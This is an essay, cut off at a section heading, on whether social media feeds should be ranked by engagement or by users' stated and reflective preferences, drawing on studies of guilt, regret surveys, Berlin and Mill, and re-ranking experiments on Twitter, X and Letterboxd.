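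The researchers call the drained state "ego depletion". Psychologists have since struggled to replicate the laboratory effect that the term first described, in which exerting self-control on one task makes people worse at the next. The survey depends less on that effect, because it asked people how worn out they had felt. Its main weakness, as The Psychologist points out, is that it was not an experiment. When television fails to refresh someone, she may feel guilty because she concludes that she wasted the evening.

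Grady, Ellithorpe and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Television Harms Relaxation, Games Help Us Detach?*, found a similar link in reports of bedtime media use from 205 students and 202 other American adults. Each extra point of guilt, on a scale from 0 to 10, went with 0.45 points less relaxation on a scale of the same length. People who felt guiltier also felt less in control and found it harder to stop thinking about their worries. This study can't establish the direction of causation either.

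Grady and colleagues also coded the programmes that people named. Intellectually demanding ones, such as hard-hitting documentaries, were associated with 0.84 points less relaxation than easier ones, after allowing for guilt and other features. Only about 190 of the reports were specific enough to code, so the estimate is rough. Still, it is some evidence that a history documentary late at night is less relaxing than an easier programme, and the person requesting it on Sunday may not take that into account.

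### When phone use is a welcome break

*What Makes Smartphone Use Meaningful or Meaningless?* (Lukoff, Yu and colleagues, 2018) followed 45 American adults for two weeks. An Android app recorded 86,402 uses of other apps and interrupted 9,318 of them with short questions. After some uses, it asked participants how much they felt they had spent their time on something meaningful. The researchers also interviewed 11 of the participants.

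On a seven-point scale, people rated browsing social media 0.67 points lower than productive uses such as checking a bank balance, and entertainment 0.56 points lower. Whatever they were doing, they rated using an app out of habit 0.68 points lower than using it for a specific purpose. Why people opened an app therefore mattered about as much to their ratings as what they did in it. Deciding to watch something silly is different from picking up the phone without thinking, as one participant did ten minutes after promising her fiancé not to look at it.

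People also reported a specific purpose less often at the end of a use (55.7 percent) than at the start (65.6 percent). Lukoff and colleagues take this as a sign that intentions erode. But the app asked the questions at the end only after uses of at least 15 seconds, so some of the decline may come from leaving out quick, purposeful uses such as checking the weather.

In the interviews, some participants valued breaks that they didn't consider meaningful. A man who worked in customer service looked at his phone to stay calm after callers swore at him. A parent of three used apps and games to relax in a hectic kitchen. A self-described "sociable introvert" used her phone to get five minutes away from people at a party. Lukoff and colleagues call these "micro escapes". Five of the 11 said their phones helped them cool down when upset or stressed.

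Tiredness and boredom were different. One participant went on Facebook when bored or stuck on a piece of writing, never felt better for it, and couldn't explain why it kept happening. Another scrolled more as the night went on and thought it a waste of time. That is a problem for defenders of momentary choice, who often use the exhausted viewer as an example. Her request for something undemanding may be reasonable, but an endless feed may not give her the rest she wants. Guilt may also have spoiled these breaks, as Reinecke and colleagues would suggest, and we can't tell from eleven interviews whether the feed or the guilt was responsible.

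### What a regret score measures

People may rate their time poorly out of guilt, but platforms that rank by regret, or by whether people considered their time well spent, treat a poor rating as a sign of loss. Lukoff and colleagues note that in an earlier study of Facebook, people answered a question about whether their time was meaningful almost exactly as they answered questions about whether they had wasted it or done something useful. Someone who watches a comedy to recover from a bad day may rate it poorly on all three questions, even if it helped.

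In a made-up example, a tired viewer watches a comedy one night and a documentary the next. The comedy does her little harm, but the documentary does more because she can't follow it and goes to bed still tense. Her regret about each is the sum of that harm and any guilt she feels when the platform asks her about it.

| | Comedy | Documentary |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1 | 4 |
| Guilt the next morning | 4 | 0 |
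| **Regret the next morning** | **5** | **4** |
| Guilt a year later | 1 | 0 |
| **Regret a year later** | **2** | **4** |

A platform that favours whatever people regret least might show a viewer documentaries if it asked about her regrets the next morning, but comedies if it asked a year later. A company is unlikely to wait a year to train its ranker, so it would probably use the next morning's answer.

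The question may also add to the guilt. A viewer who has just enjoyed a comedy may start to doubt that it was worth her time when the platform asks her whether it was. If guilt does reduce recovery, she will rest less well, and the platform's question will have lowered her next answer.

Not all regret about scrolling is guilt, however. Harris (2026), in *Stop doomscrolling*, reports University of Sussex research on 21 leisure activities. People scrolled social media more often than they did any of the others, but rated it lowest for enjoyment. Guilt may have lowered those ratings too, but the activity people do most and enjoy least is unlikely to be an innocent pleasure. At the end of Lukoff's study, participants also said they wanted to spend less time on social media, though two weeks of questions about meaning may have influenced them.

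A platform could separate guilt from loss to some extent by asking about them separately. It might ask one random group of viewers whether they enjoyed the evening, another whether they felt rested, and a third whether they felt guilty. If viewers enjoyed a type of clip and felt rested after it, but felt bad about having watched, the platform would have little reason to demote it. The case is harder when a viewer's guilt ruins her rest. She then loses something by watching gossip, even if her standard is silly. She could avoid that loss by giving up the standard, but a ranker can't do that for her and can only show her less gossip.

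### Asking about rest

Reformers can reply that reflection doesn't require anyone to choose history. A person can think carefully about her life and conclude that she needs more idle evenings. Keinan and Kivetz describe earlier research by Kivetz and Itamar Simonson in which some people who thought themselves too strict chose a luxury as a reward over cash of equal or greater value, so that they couldn't spend the reward on necessities. They planned this indulgence when the reward was some way off, but switched to the cash when it was imminent. Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2019) cite Loewenstein for the view that such excessive farsightedness is itself a failure of self-control.

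Many people also seem comfortable with their entertainment. The bedtime viewers in the study by Grady and colleagues rated their guilt at about 2 out of 10 on average and their relaxation at about 9. Erdmann and Dienlin (2022) partly replicated an earlier study of binge-watching, and found that people who did more of it felt more autonomous. They also linked it to recovery and enjoyment. These links are correlations, and by one criterion the replication reproduced only 42 percent of the original effects. Still, the results don't suggest that everyone who watches several episodes in a row is acting against their own wishes.

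On this reply, the problem is that the questions remind people of their duties and never mention rest. "Was this worth your time?" could become "Did this help you unwind?", and a settings page could ask how much of the week someone wants to keep for doing nothing useful. Those questions favor rest instead. In the lottery experiment, changing "tomorrow" to "ten years" doubled the share of students who chose the nightlife magazine, even though both groups had stopped to reflect.

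A reformer could ask people how they expect to feel about a clip tomorrow and in ten years, and act only when the answers agree. The platform could then safely demote a clip that people expect to regret at both times. The answers would disagree about a clip that people expect to feel guilty about tomorrow and forget by next month, as they probably would with most gossip. For those clips, the platform could rely on users' explicit requests, including requests for rest. A user who has set aside the hour after ten at night for rubbish has already thought about it, so the platform needn't ask her the next morning whether it was worthwhile.

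## Whether the reflective ideal belongs to users or to designers

The person who decides whether a survey asks about rest or about time well spent usually works for the platform. Critics therefore suspect that a feed ranked by reflective preferences would follow the preferences designers wish users had.

This suspicion combines three complaints. One is that designers write their own tastes into the ideal. Another is that the few, unusual people who answer surveys and adjust settings define the ideal for everyone else. The third is that companies can use an imagined better self to dismiss the life a person actually leads. A platform might be guilty of only one, and fixing one may not fix the others.

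### Designers' tastes

Lyngs and colleagues recall a complaint about Warren Teitelman's "Do What I Mean" software, which corrected misspelled commands and misplaced parentheses. Programmers who preferred a rival system said it seemed tuned to the typing mistakes that Teitelman himself tended to make. If they were right, he could have built his own habits into the software without meaning to impose them on anyone, because he had to guess what people meant and his own typing was the most readily available example.

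John Reith, who ran the BBC in its early years, deliberately imposed his standards. In a passage reprinted in Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*, he wrote that the BBC's responsibility was to bring everything that was best into as many homes as possible. When some people complained that the BBC gave the public what it needed instead of what it wanted, Reith answered that "few know what they want, and very few what they need".

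Reith's own taste influenced what the early BBC counted as best. It accepted opera, chamber music, brass bands and dance music but not jazz, which he disliked, according to Gresham College (2020). His staff generally pictured their listeners as the kind of people they mixed with, according to the University of Oxford's *Listening to the Listeners*. Cecil Lewis, a senior manager who also appeared on *The Children's Hour*, assumed that every child had a nanny who called them to a hot bath and bed. At the time, 80 percent of the population had left school at 14 and had no nanny.

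A survey of listeners would have corrected Lewis's mistake, but it would probably not have changed the policy on jazz, because Reith thought few listeners knew what they wanted.

Reith could have defended his policy with an argument from the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill. In *Utilitarianism*, Mill holds that some pleasures are better than others in kind, and he offers a test that isn't supposed to depend on any one person's taste. Gibbs (1986) explains in *Higher and Lower Pleasures* that Mill lets experienced judges decide. If all or almost all people "competently acquainted" with two pleasures decidedly prefer one, that one is more valuable. The full passage, reprinted by SparkNotes, adds that they must prefer it even though it brings more discontent, and must be unwilling to give it up for any amount of the other.

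A platform could run a similar test on its own users, much as Nichola proposed at Gamaface when she wanted wiser users to guide younger ones. But it would have to decide who counts as a competent judge. For example, it might have to choose between all 1,000 users who have tried both gossip and history and the 200 of them who have watched at least ten hours of each.

| Who counts as a judge | Number of judges | Prefer history |
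|---|---|---|
| Watched ten hours of each | 200 | 150 (75%) |
| Tried both | 1,000 | 390 (39%) |

A rule that counts only the opinions of people who have watched at least ten hours of history leaves out most people who disliked it, because they gave up long before then. A designer who loves history could adopt that rule in good faith and conclude that experienced viewers agree with her.

Mill also argued that people who disagreed with the judges either knew only one of the two pleasures or knew both but chose the lower one out of weakness. Hardly anyone's preference for gossip could then count against the ranking.

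Technology companies have also adopted ideals of this kind. "Time well spent" began as the slogan of reformers within the industry. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg said that his personal challenge for the year included making sure that time on Facebook was time well spent. A week later, as Lyngs and colleagues note, he told product teams to shift their focus from relevant content to helping people have "more meaningful social interactions". Many users may well have wanted that, but someone who was content using Facebook mostly to read the news now had a feed designed around a different idea of time well spent.

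Ben Tarnoff and Moira Weigel argued in the Guardian that year that the movement left decisions about humane technology to a small group within the industry, when society as a whole ought to make them. Longreads' *Can Tech Become Ethical If It Learns to Be Mindful First* (2019) gives an idea of who belonged to the movement. It describes the audience at one San Francisco presentation as "the concerned citizens of Silicon Valley". A woman who spoke to the magazine about the industry's troubles had worked on technology policy in Barack Obama's White House, held a fellowship at Harvard Divinity School, and now ran an organisation devoted to technology and well-being.

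People who mostly know others with demanding jobs and full bookshelves may assume that an evening spent watching clips is wasted, much as Lewis took nannies for granted. The reformers' backgrounds don't make them wrong about autoplay, though.

Researchers can bring in outside standards too. When Kim and colleagues reported that young adults wanted higher-quality feeds than engagement ranking gave them, they measured quality by the reliability ratings that the company NewsGuard gives to news sources. Using these ratings was reasonable because the researchers could not adjust them to suit their results, and because participants mentioned trustworthiness more often than any other value. But if a person trusts an outlet that NewsGuard rates poorly, the study would count her wish for more of it as a wish for low-quality news, even though she would not describe it that way.

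### Who answers surveys and changes settings

Designers who distrust their own tastes can ask users instead, but only some users respond. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people rarely use controls such as "see less often" buttons, and that these controls often have little effect when used.

A survey by the consultancy MTM seems to contradict this. According to Decision Marketing's *Social media fans direct algorithms to a different beat*, 94 percent of regular social media users have taken action to manage what algorithms show them. Both findings could be true, because the 94 percent includes people who have told the platform only one thing in a year, for example by hiding a single post. The figure is also self-reported.

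A low response rate does little harm if the people who respond are typical, but if they aren't, a survey can exaggerate demand even when every answer is sincere. Suppose 30 percent of a platform's users have degrees, and 10 percent of graduates answer a survey, compared with 2 percent of everyone else. Suppose also that 60 percent of graduates and 30 percent of the others want more history. Graduates then supply 68 percent of the answers, and about half of all respondents ask for more history, although only 39 percent of users want it.

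The platform could correct the total by giving more weight to answers from people without degrees. It would need to know who has a degree, and the few non-graduates who answered would have to resemble the many who did not. They might not, because people who answer may care more about their feeds than others do, whatever their education.

Individual feeds are harder to correct, because Facebook relies on predicted survey answers for nearly everyone. If most of the real answers come from graduates, the model learns mainly what watching a clip to the end means for a graduate. Its prediction for a non-graduate who never answers a survey may be wrong without anyone at the company being able to tell. Facebook also picks viewing sessions at random, so someone who opens the app ten times a day is more likely to be surveyed than someone who opens it once.

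The research behind these reforms has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues recruited people who spent more than six hours a week on a paid research site, and 12 of their final 20 participants were students. Carroll and colleagues recruited theirs through social media posts, university Slack channels and personal contacts. Studies with such samples can show that a tool works for some people, but not that most people want what the participants want.

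### What larger polls found

National polls reach people who would never volunteer for a study of feeds. In YouGov's 2026 poll, *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, Americans preferred chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46 to 26 percent, but the heaviest users of social media preferred algorithmic feeds by 44 to 38 percent.

Engagement ranking learns most from the people who use a platform most, so these two results influence it unequally. Suppose the heaviest users are a fifth of a platform's users, and each spends five hours on it for every hour that anyone else spends. If the poll's figures applied to this platform and every hour of use counted as a vote, the lead for chronological feeds would shrink from 20 points to about 8. Clicks and watch time therefore come from an unrepresentative group too, in this case one that likes algorithms more than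 most people do.

Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), an Italian report on YouGov's findings, suggests that the most frequent users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to appreciate it. But people who already liked algorithmic feeds may have become the most frequent users, and a single poll can't distinguish between these explanations. If people use a platform heavily because its feed suits them, their approval counts in the feed's favour, but if months of use produced that approval, it is weaker evidence that the feed was good for them at the start.

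Preferences also differ greatly by age. In an earlier poll, YouGov found that adults under 30 preferred algorithmic displays by 51 to 30 percent, while older adults preferred chronological ones by 57 to 16 percent. The share of under-30s who preferred algorithmic displays had risen from 38 percent in March 2023. A designer in her forties who assumed that everyone really wanted a chronological feed would be wrong about most younger users.

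People's objections to algorithms may also be milder than a choice between two options suggests. When YouGov asked about each system separately, 76 percent of Americans called chronological display a good idea and 48 percent said the same of algorithmic ordering, so at least 24 percent must have approved of both.

These polls count against the claim that only an elite is dissatisfied with engagement ranking. YouGov's *Most Britons have a negative view of social media companies* also found widespread discontent, with 57 percent of Britons viewing the companies negatively and 13 percent favourably. The negative share was 44 percent among people aged 18 to 24, 46 percent among supporters of the right-wing party Reform UK, and 74 percent among Greens. But people can dislike a company without wanting a more serious feed, and differences by age or party don't show whether people with more education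 ask for different things.

The polls give even less support to designers who want to choose an ideal for everybody. In the poll that asked about age, only 4 percent of Americans wanted an editorial team or an appointed user to select the posts. A chronological feed is popular perhaps partly because it doesn't require anyone to judge what is good for users. Nieman Lab (2023) likewise reported that people were wary of both algorithms and editors choosing their news.

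### Berlin on the "real" self

The complaint about an imagined better self is much older than recommenders. Its best-known source is *Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin, 1969), which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin first gave as a lecture at Oxford in 1958. Berlin distinguishes negative liberty, the area in which other people leave a person alone, from positive liberty, which is being one's own master. He worried that when believers in self-mastery divide a person into a "real" self that reasons and plans and a "lower" self that pursues immediate pleasure, anyone who claims to speak for the real self can overrule the person in that person's own name.

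A platform might claim that history would be better for a user than gossip, or that she would choose history if she were wiser. Berlin accepts that such claims can be true, and that they sometimes justify overriding people. He objects to the further claim that she has already chosen history because her real self wants it. He calls this a "monstrous impersonation". It equates what she would choose if she were different with what she does choose, and nothing she says or does can count as evidence against the claim.

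Berlin put the point more simply in a 1962 television interview, which the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty* reproduces, when he said that "curtailing freedom isn't the same as freedom." In the same answer he accepted that people may need goods such as security or culture whether or not they want them. By this standard, Reith was fairly candid when he said he knew what listeners needed, and more candid than a company that demotes gossip because it thinks gossip is bad for people and then tells them the new feed shows what they truly want.

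Few reformers go as far as the people Berlin was attacking, who appealed to a hidden self that is "belied by all that they overtly feel and do and say". Ruth overtly said what she wants when she typed a request for fewer celebrity clips. A person who goes to bed annoyed at having lost an evening overtly feels that annoyance, and it is as much a part of her life as watching the clips. A platform can act on such evidence without inventing a better self for the user.

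The objection applies more strongly to the "considered" preferences of Lazar and colleagues, because a company has to reconstruct them. The more it has to fill in, the more its own idea of a sensible person affects the answer. Its response to a user who disagrees can show whether it has gone too far. If Ruth writes that she has thought it over and likes gossip after all, the company can drop the demotion or treat her message as another lapse. In the second case, the company is deciding what her ideal self wants, regardless of what she says.

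Demoting a clip is seldom coercion in Berlin's sense, which requires deliberate interference with what a person could otherwise do. Ruth, for example, can still search for the gossip. But in setting out Kant's views, Berlin adds that reformers who manipulate people towards goals those people may not see treat them as objects without wills of their own. In this respect, a small demotion that Ruth doesn't know about may be worse than a large one she asked for.

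Mill trusted competent judges, but he too would have opposed compulsion. Berlin quotes his view that the mistakes people make against advice do far less harm than allowing others to force on them what those others think is good for them. Berlin did not object to self-mastery itself, and he later called positive liberty "a valid universal goal", in a passage quoted in Wikipedia's *Two Concepts of Liberty*.

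Berlin's objection also applies to some defences of engagement ranking. He notes that people can manipulate negative liberty in the same way, by deciding that only the "real" person deserves to be left alone. Suppose a user complains about her feed and the company replies that her watch time shows she loves it. The company is claiming to know a truer self than the one who complained, but it infers that self from her behaviour rather than her ideals.

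### Letting users write the ideal

Platforms could avoid much of this by letting each user write her own ideal. CTRL-Rec, the system that Carroll and colleagues built, lets people steer an ordinary recommender by typing what they want. They might ask it never to recommend war films, or to hide political content after eight in the evening. The basic formula adds one term to the usual score:

Score = usual score + w × predicted fit with the request

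Here w is the weight on the request. Carroll and colleagues predicted the fit by having a large language model judge how well films matched about 220,000 simulated requests, then training a faster model to imitate its judgements. The faster model can score a whole catalogue, so a request affects both which items the system retrieves and how it orders them.

In a test of CTRL-Rec, 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films, each spent eight minutes looking for films with filters for genre and decade, and another eight with both the filters and CTRL-Rec. On seven-point scales, they rated their control at 5.4 with CTRL-Rec and 4.4 without it, and their satisfaction with the recommendations at 5.7 and 4.9. The largest difference was in how easily they could express their preferences, which they rated at 6.2 with CTRL-Rec and 3.2 without it. They marked 16 percent of the recommended films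 as interesting with CTRL-Rec and 14 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

One participant wrote a detailed request, then deliberately made it vaguer, explaining, "I don't want to just be given exactly what I want". A designer listing worthy values for users to choose from might well have left out surprise.

The study doesn't show how CTRL-Rec would work for most people. The participants were Letterboxd users, who tend to be film enthusiasts with more to say about films than a typical viewer, and they were taking part in a paid half-hour session. Nobody checked whether they still agreed with their requests a month later. If few people write requests once the novelty wears off, CTRL-Rec would give good control to the minority who already use settings.

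Teitelman's problem also arises when a user asks for "thoughtful" videos, because a language model decides which videos are thoughtful, and the people who trained it influenced that decision. In CTRL-Rec, one language model wrote the practice requests and another judged how well films fitted them. "Do What I Mean" could partly address the problem by pausing to ask whether the user accepted a correction. Compass similarly asks whether a video matches a topic. A platform could also show the user ten videos it has labelled thoughtful and let her cross out any she doesn't find thoughtful.

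Friedman's argument implies that even an ideal a user writes herself may come from her upbringing. A company that wrote a better request for her would add one more outside influence. The company can do more for her by making the request easy to find, change and delete.

The weight given to the request matters as much as its wording. In their experiments, Carroll and colleagues got better results when they ranked films separately by the usual score and by fit with the request, then blended the two ranks. The blended rank is (1 − w) times the first rank plus w times the second, and the item with the lower result is placed higher. They set w at 0.995, so the request decided almost everything. Suppose a gossip clip ranks 1st on the usual score and 400th on fit with a request for history, while a history clip ranks 300th and 5th. At that weight, the gossip clip's blended rank is about 398 and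 the history clip's is about 6.5, so the history clip is placed higher.

| Weight on the request | Gossip clip | History clip | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 398.0 | 6.5 | History |
| 0.4 | 160.6 | 182.0 | Gossip |

The user typed the same words in both cases, but the order changes when the weight falls below about 0.43. If the company sets the weight and keeps it secret, the ideal she wrote may have no effect. Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms could easily let users set the weight themselves.

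### Who chooses when the user does not

Engagement ranking also depends on decisions by a few people. According to Carroll and colleagues, platforms typically choose their weights through A/B tests, in which random groups of users get different versions of a feed. Users' behaviour determines which version scores higher, but the company decides what to measure and how long to wait. X's engineers decided that a reply between mutual contacts should count four times as much as other replies. Randy's question about what entitles Silicon Valley to decide for other people also applies to those engineers.

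Berlin rejected the idea that liberty is simply the ability to do what one wishes. If it were, a tyrant or "hidden persuader" could set people free by conditioning them to want only what he had planned for them. The same objection applies to the defense that engagement ranking at least gives people what they want, whoever sets the weights. If a recommender feeds someone gossip for a year, it may have created the appetite for gossip that it now satisfies, even if nobody planned the result.

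The charge of elitism is therefore strongest when a company infers a single ideal for all its users, doesn't tell them what it is, and treats their disagreement as weakness. Reith's BBC at least stated its aims openly, and early radio could not offer every listener a different programme. A platform can, so it has less excuse for a single standard. The charge is much weaker when a user writes a request for her own feed, can see what it changes, and can withdraw it at any time. The designers' tastes then matter only in how their tool interprets and weights her request.

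Some governments are trying to guarantee part of this by law. New Australian regulations will require platforms to let users make a chronological feed their default, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Australia moves to enable algorithm opt-outs*. Australia's parliament passed online safety laws with an algorithm feature in November 2026, according to Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026). Teach Us Consent, which campaigned for the change, is now asking the British government to make recommendation feeds opt-in. The campaign has elite backing, including two former prime ministers and several charities, but its founder, Chanel Contos, describes the aim as giving people a choice over whether they have a recommendation feed at all. Users could still choose to spend an hour on gossip under such a law.

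An opt-in rule and an opt-out rule offer the same choice to people who use the settings. People who don't would get a chronological feed under an opt-in rule and a recommender under an opt-out rule. If most people leave their settings alone, whoever sets the default chooses their feed. A chronological default avoids judging which of a person's desires is better, but it favours accounts that post often, and YouGov's figures suggest that many users under 30 would not want it.

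A platform could ask every new user to choose a feed, with no option selected in advance, and ask again after a few months, when they know what each feed is like. Some people would still dismiss the question, so the platform would have to choose for them, and it could not treat their silence as endorsement.

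## What happens when feeds are ranked by stated preferences

Whoever chooses the default feed needs to know what a feed based on users' answers would contain and whether people would keep using it. Several research teams have built or simulated such feeds, mostly with posts from X. The teams asked people quite different questions, and only one asked what they would ideally want to read.

### Twitter feeds re-ranked by users' answers

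*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that each person's engagement feed would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed, as a chronological feed. An average of 2.35 tweets appeared in both feeds, so each person had about 18 different tweets to judge.

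Participants saw the tweets in random order and described the emotions each one expressed and made them feel. If a tweet was political, they also said which way it leaned and whether it was hostile to the other side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. "Yes" counted as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1.

Participants rated the engagement feed slightly higher than the chronological one overall, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much ratings vary from person to person. On the scale from −1 to 1, that is about 0.53 versus 0.51. But they rated the engagement feed's political tweets 0.18 SD lower than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the engagement feed, which the slight preference in this study hardly explains.

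The question measured a stated preference. Milli and colleagues regard survey answers as more reflective than clicks, and participants had at least thought about each tweet's tone before answering. However, nobody asked them whether they approved of wanting such tweets. Describing a tweet as angry or hostile may also have made them more likely to say they didn't want it.

The researchers then used the answers to simulate a third feed for each person, containing the ten tweets they had rated highest, with ties broken at random. They had not planned this analysis in advance, unlike the comparison of the first two feeds. The figures in the table come from the longer preprint of the same title (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) and show how far each feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations. The last column shows a variant that breaks ties in favor of less hostile tweets.

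| | Engagement | Stated preference | Stated preference, less hostile first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger in the tweets | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Political hostility | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | +1.1 | +1.1 |

Tweets in the stated-preference feed were much less angry and partisan than those in the engagement feed, and they made readers happier. But they were still slightly angrier than those in a feed of the latest tweets. The large number in the last row is expected, because sorting tweets by people's ratings is bound to raise the average rating.

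The stated-preference feed was less partisan mostly because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. It also reduced hostility towards the reader's own side, but barely reduced hostility towards the other side, which appeared in 34 percent of political tweets in the engagement feed and 33 percent in the stated-preference feed. The researchers found no significant difference between the two feeds' effects on readers' opinions of either side.

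### What the ties decided

The variant in the last column took half a point off any tweet that expressed political hostility. A hostile tweet that the reader wanted to see scored 0.5, still above a tweet that left them indifferent, so the change only reordered tweets with the same rating. Yet it cut the share of political tweets attacking the reader's opponents to 17 percent, and readers got just as much of what they had asked for.

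This was possible because users could give only three answers, which produces many ties. Suppose someone says yes to 12 of 18 tweets, is indifferent to three and says no to three. Their average rating is 0.5, close to the real averages. The feed takes only ten of the 12, so something other than their answers has to decide which two to leave out. A platform choosing from thousands of posts would have far more ties, so its rule for breaking them could shape the feed as much as users' answers do.

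Users didn't ask for this rule; the researchers chose it because they wanted less hostility, so the complaint about designers' tastes applies to it. But they also chose to break ties randomly. A platform would more likely break them by predicted engagement, which might bring back some of the anger. A company that says its feed follows what users say they want should also say how it chooses among the many items they want equally.

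### How far the Twitter results extend

The small pool limits what the simulation can show. The feed had to include more than half of the 18 available tweets, ten of which the engagement algorithm had picked. Milli and colleagues point out that people might welcome respectful tweets from political opponents, but that the pool may have contained few of them. The other side's tweets may therefore have been dropped more because people dislike being insulted than because they dislike disagreement. With a larger pool, the same people might have chosen a more varied feed.

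Nobody used the simulated feed, so the study can't show whether people would have come back to it the next day. It also can't show how authors would have adapted. If Twitter had rewarded tweets that people say they want, some authors would have changed what they posted, which would have changed the chronological feed too. Participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than American Twitter users generally. They also had to install an extension and answer questions about some twenty tweets in a row, which is tiring and unlike scrolling.

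### Race, religion and party

An earlier study of Facebook, described by Milli and colleagues, found that stated preferences had the opposite effect on in-group favouritism. Agan, Davenport, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2023) defined in-groups by race or religion and found that ranking by engagement increased people's exposure to posts from their own group, while ranking by stated preferences reduced it. They attributed this to algorithms learning the biases of quick, automatic thinking when trained on the behaviour it produces.

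The Twitter users asked for less from their political opponents, which suggests that slowing down to answer a question does not reduce every kind of favouritism. Milli and colleagues suggest that political favouritism may be partly deliberate. If so, reflection would remove only the biases that people disapprove of in themselves. Someone who notices that they scroll past posts by people of another race may be ashamed and try to correct it, but may decide on reflection that they were right to scroll past posts by the other party.

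Social desirability bias could also produce this contrast, because admitting to a racial preference is more embarrassing than admitting to a political one. The Facebook users' answers may have been less biased than their actual wishes. A feed built on those answers would still show them more posts from other groups, which may be good, but it wouldn't be evidence that reflection had changed what they wanted. The two studies also used different platforms and pools of posts, which may explain some of the contrast, rather than the kind of group.

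In either case, reformers can't assume that a feed based on stated preferences will be fairer or more open-minded, because it will reflect any prejudices its users endorse. Someone could accept that people's considered wishes should decide what they see and still worry about a country where everyone has asked not to hear from the other side. Showing that those wishes are sincere doesn't answer this worry, which is about how they affect other people.

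### Values and replies on X

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared feeds with what people consider important in life. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They measured how each person prioritized 19 basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including tolerance, tradition and achievement. A language model then scored how strongly posts expressed each value.

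The researchers calculated the correlation (from −1 to 1) between each person's ranking of the values and the values in different sets of posts. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well, with a correlation of 0.30. But the values that the algorithm tended to promote among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with people's own. The table gives the correlations by party, including those for posts that people engaged with over the next 24 hours.

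| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but often replied to argue. The company's code, published in 2023, gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which Democrats reply to posts that offend their values, the algorithm counts the replies as interest, and it then shows them more such posts. In a second study, the algorithm again promoted values that conflicted with Democrats' own, while the correlation between Republicans' values and those it promoted was slightly positive.

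The evidence for the loop itself is thin. Replies made up 6.8 percent of engagements, and the data on individual behaviour covered 961 engagements by 149 people, which implies only about 65 replies. The study was also observational, and Epstein and colleagues say others still have to test the explanation with experiments. Stanford University's summary, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, goes further than the paper and reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, although the likes and reposts in the table show the reverse.

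These results do not necessarily favour surveys over behaviour, since a platform could move closer to users' values by giving more weight to likes and reposts and less to replies. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports a response to the study from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. He agreed that angry replies had been bringing people more posts of the kind that provoked them. X had since given predicted replies much more weight when a friend wrote the post, and he said this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If he is right, X made a large improvement without asking users what they wanted.

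The values questionnaire is probably closer to a reflective judgement than a rating of one tweet is, because it covers priorities that people hold across their lives. But it doesn't cover what they want from a feed. A nurse who values caring for others most may have had enough of it by the evening and want jokes. An algorithm that showed her jokes would then look misaligned with her values, even though jokes are what she wants, both in the moment and on reflection.

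### Feeds ranked by chosen values

A related experiment gives some idea of how closely people's values match what they want in their feeds. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) re-ranked people's own X feeds by Schwartz's 19 values. A language model scored each post from 0 to 6 on each value. The system then multiplied each score by a weight between −1 and 1 and added up the results. For example, with a weight of 1 on caring and −0.5 on power, a post that scores 4 for caring and 2 for power gets a total of 3.

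In the first study, in March 2025, 141 people filled in a 57-item questionnaire about their values. The researchers then ranked their feeds by one of their top values at a time. Participants saw the ranked feed and their ordinary feed side by side, without labels, and chose which contained more of that value. They were right 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

In the second study, that July, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders and could watch the feed change. When they later tried to pick out the feed that followed their settings, those who had moved one slider were right 73 percent of the time, and those who had moved more than one were right 62 percent of the time. This is a problem for platforms that want to offer detailed controls, because people who can barely tell whether a feed is following their settings can't easily correct it when it goes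 wrong.

Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, slider settings had an average correlation of 0.39 with personal values. People who prized a value tended to want more of it in their feeds, but there were enough exceptions that a company inferring the settings from a values questionnaire would often get them wrong. The sliders put posts in an order almost unrelated to their ordinary ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.06.

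The slider settings were stated preferences about a feed, and the questionnaire recorded broader values. Participants in both studies were not asked whether they preferred the re-ranked feed, and they did not get to use it over time. The studies show that a platform can turn stated values into a feed that people recognise as matching those values, which has to be possible before anyone can test whether the feed is an improvement.

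Epstein told 404 Media that ranking by values could lead to "value echo chambers", where people see only content that agrees with their values. He speculated that many people care about seeing a range of views, though he had no data on this. The Twitter users who dropped their opponents' tweets are some evidence against this, though those tweets may have been unusually unpleasant.

### Articles people would ideally read

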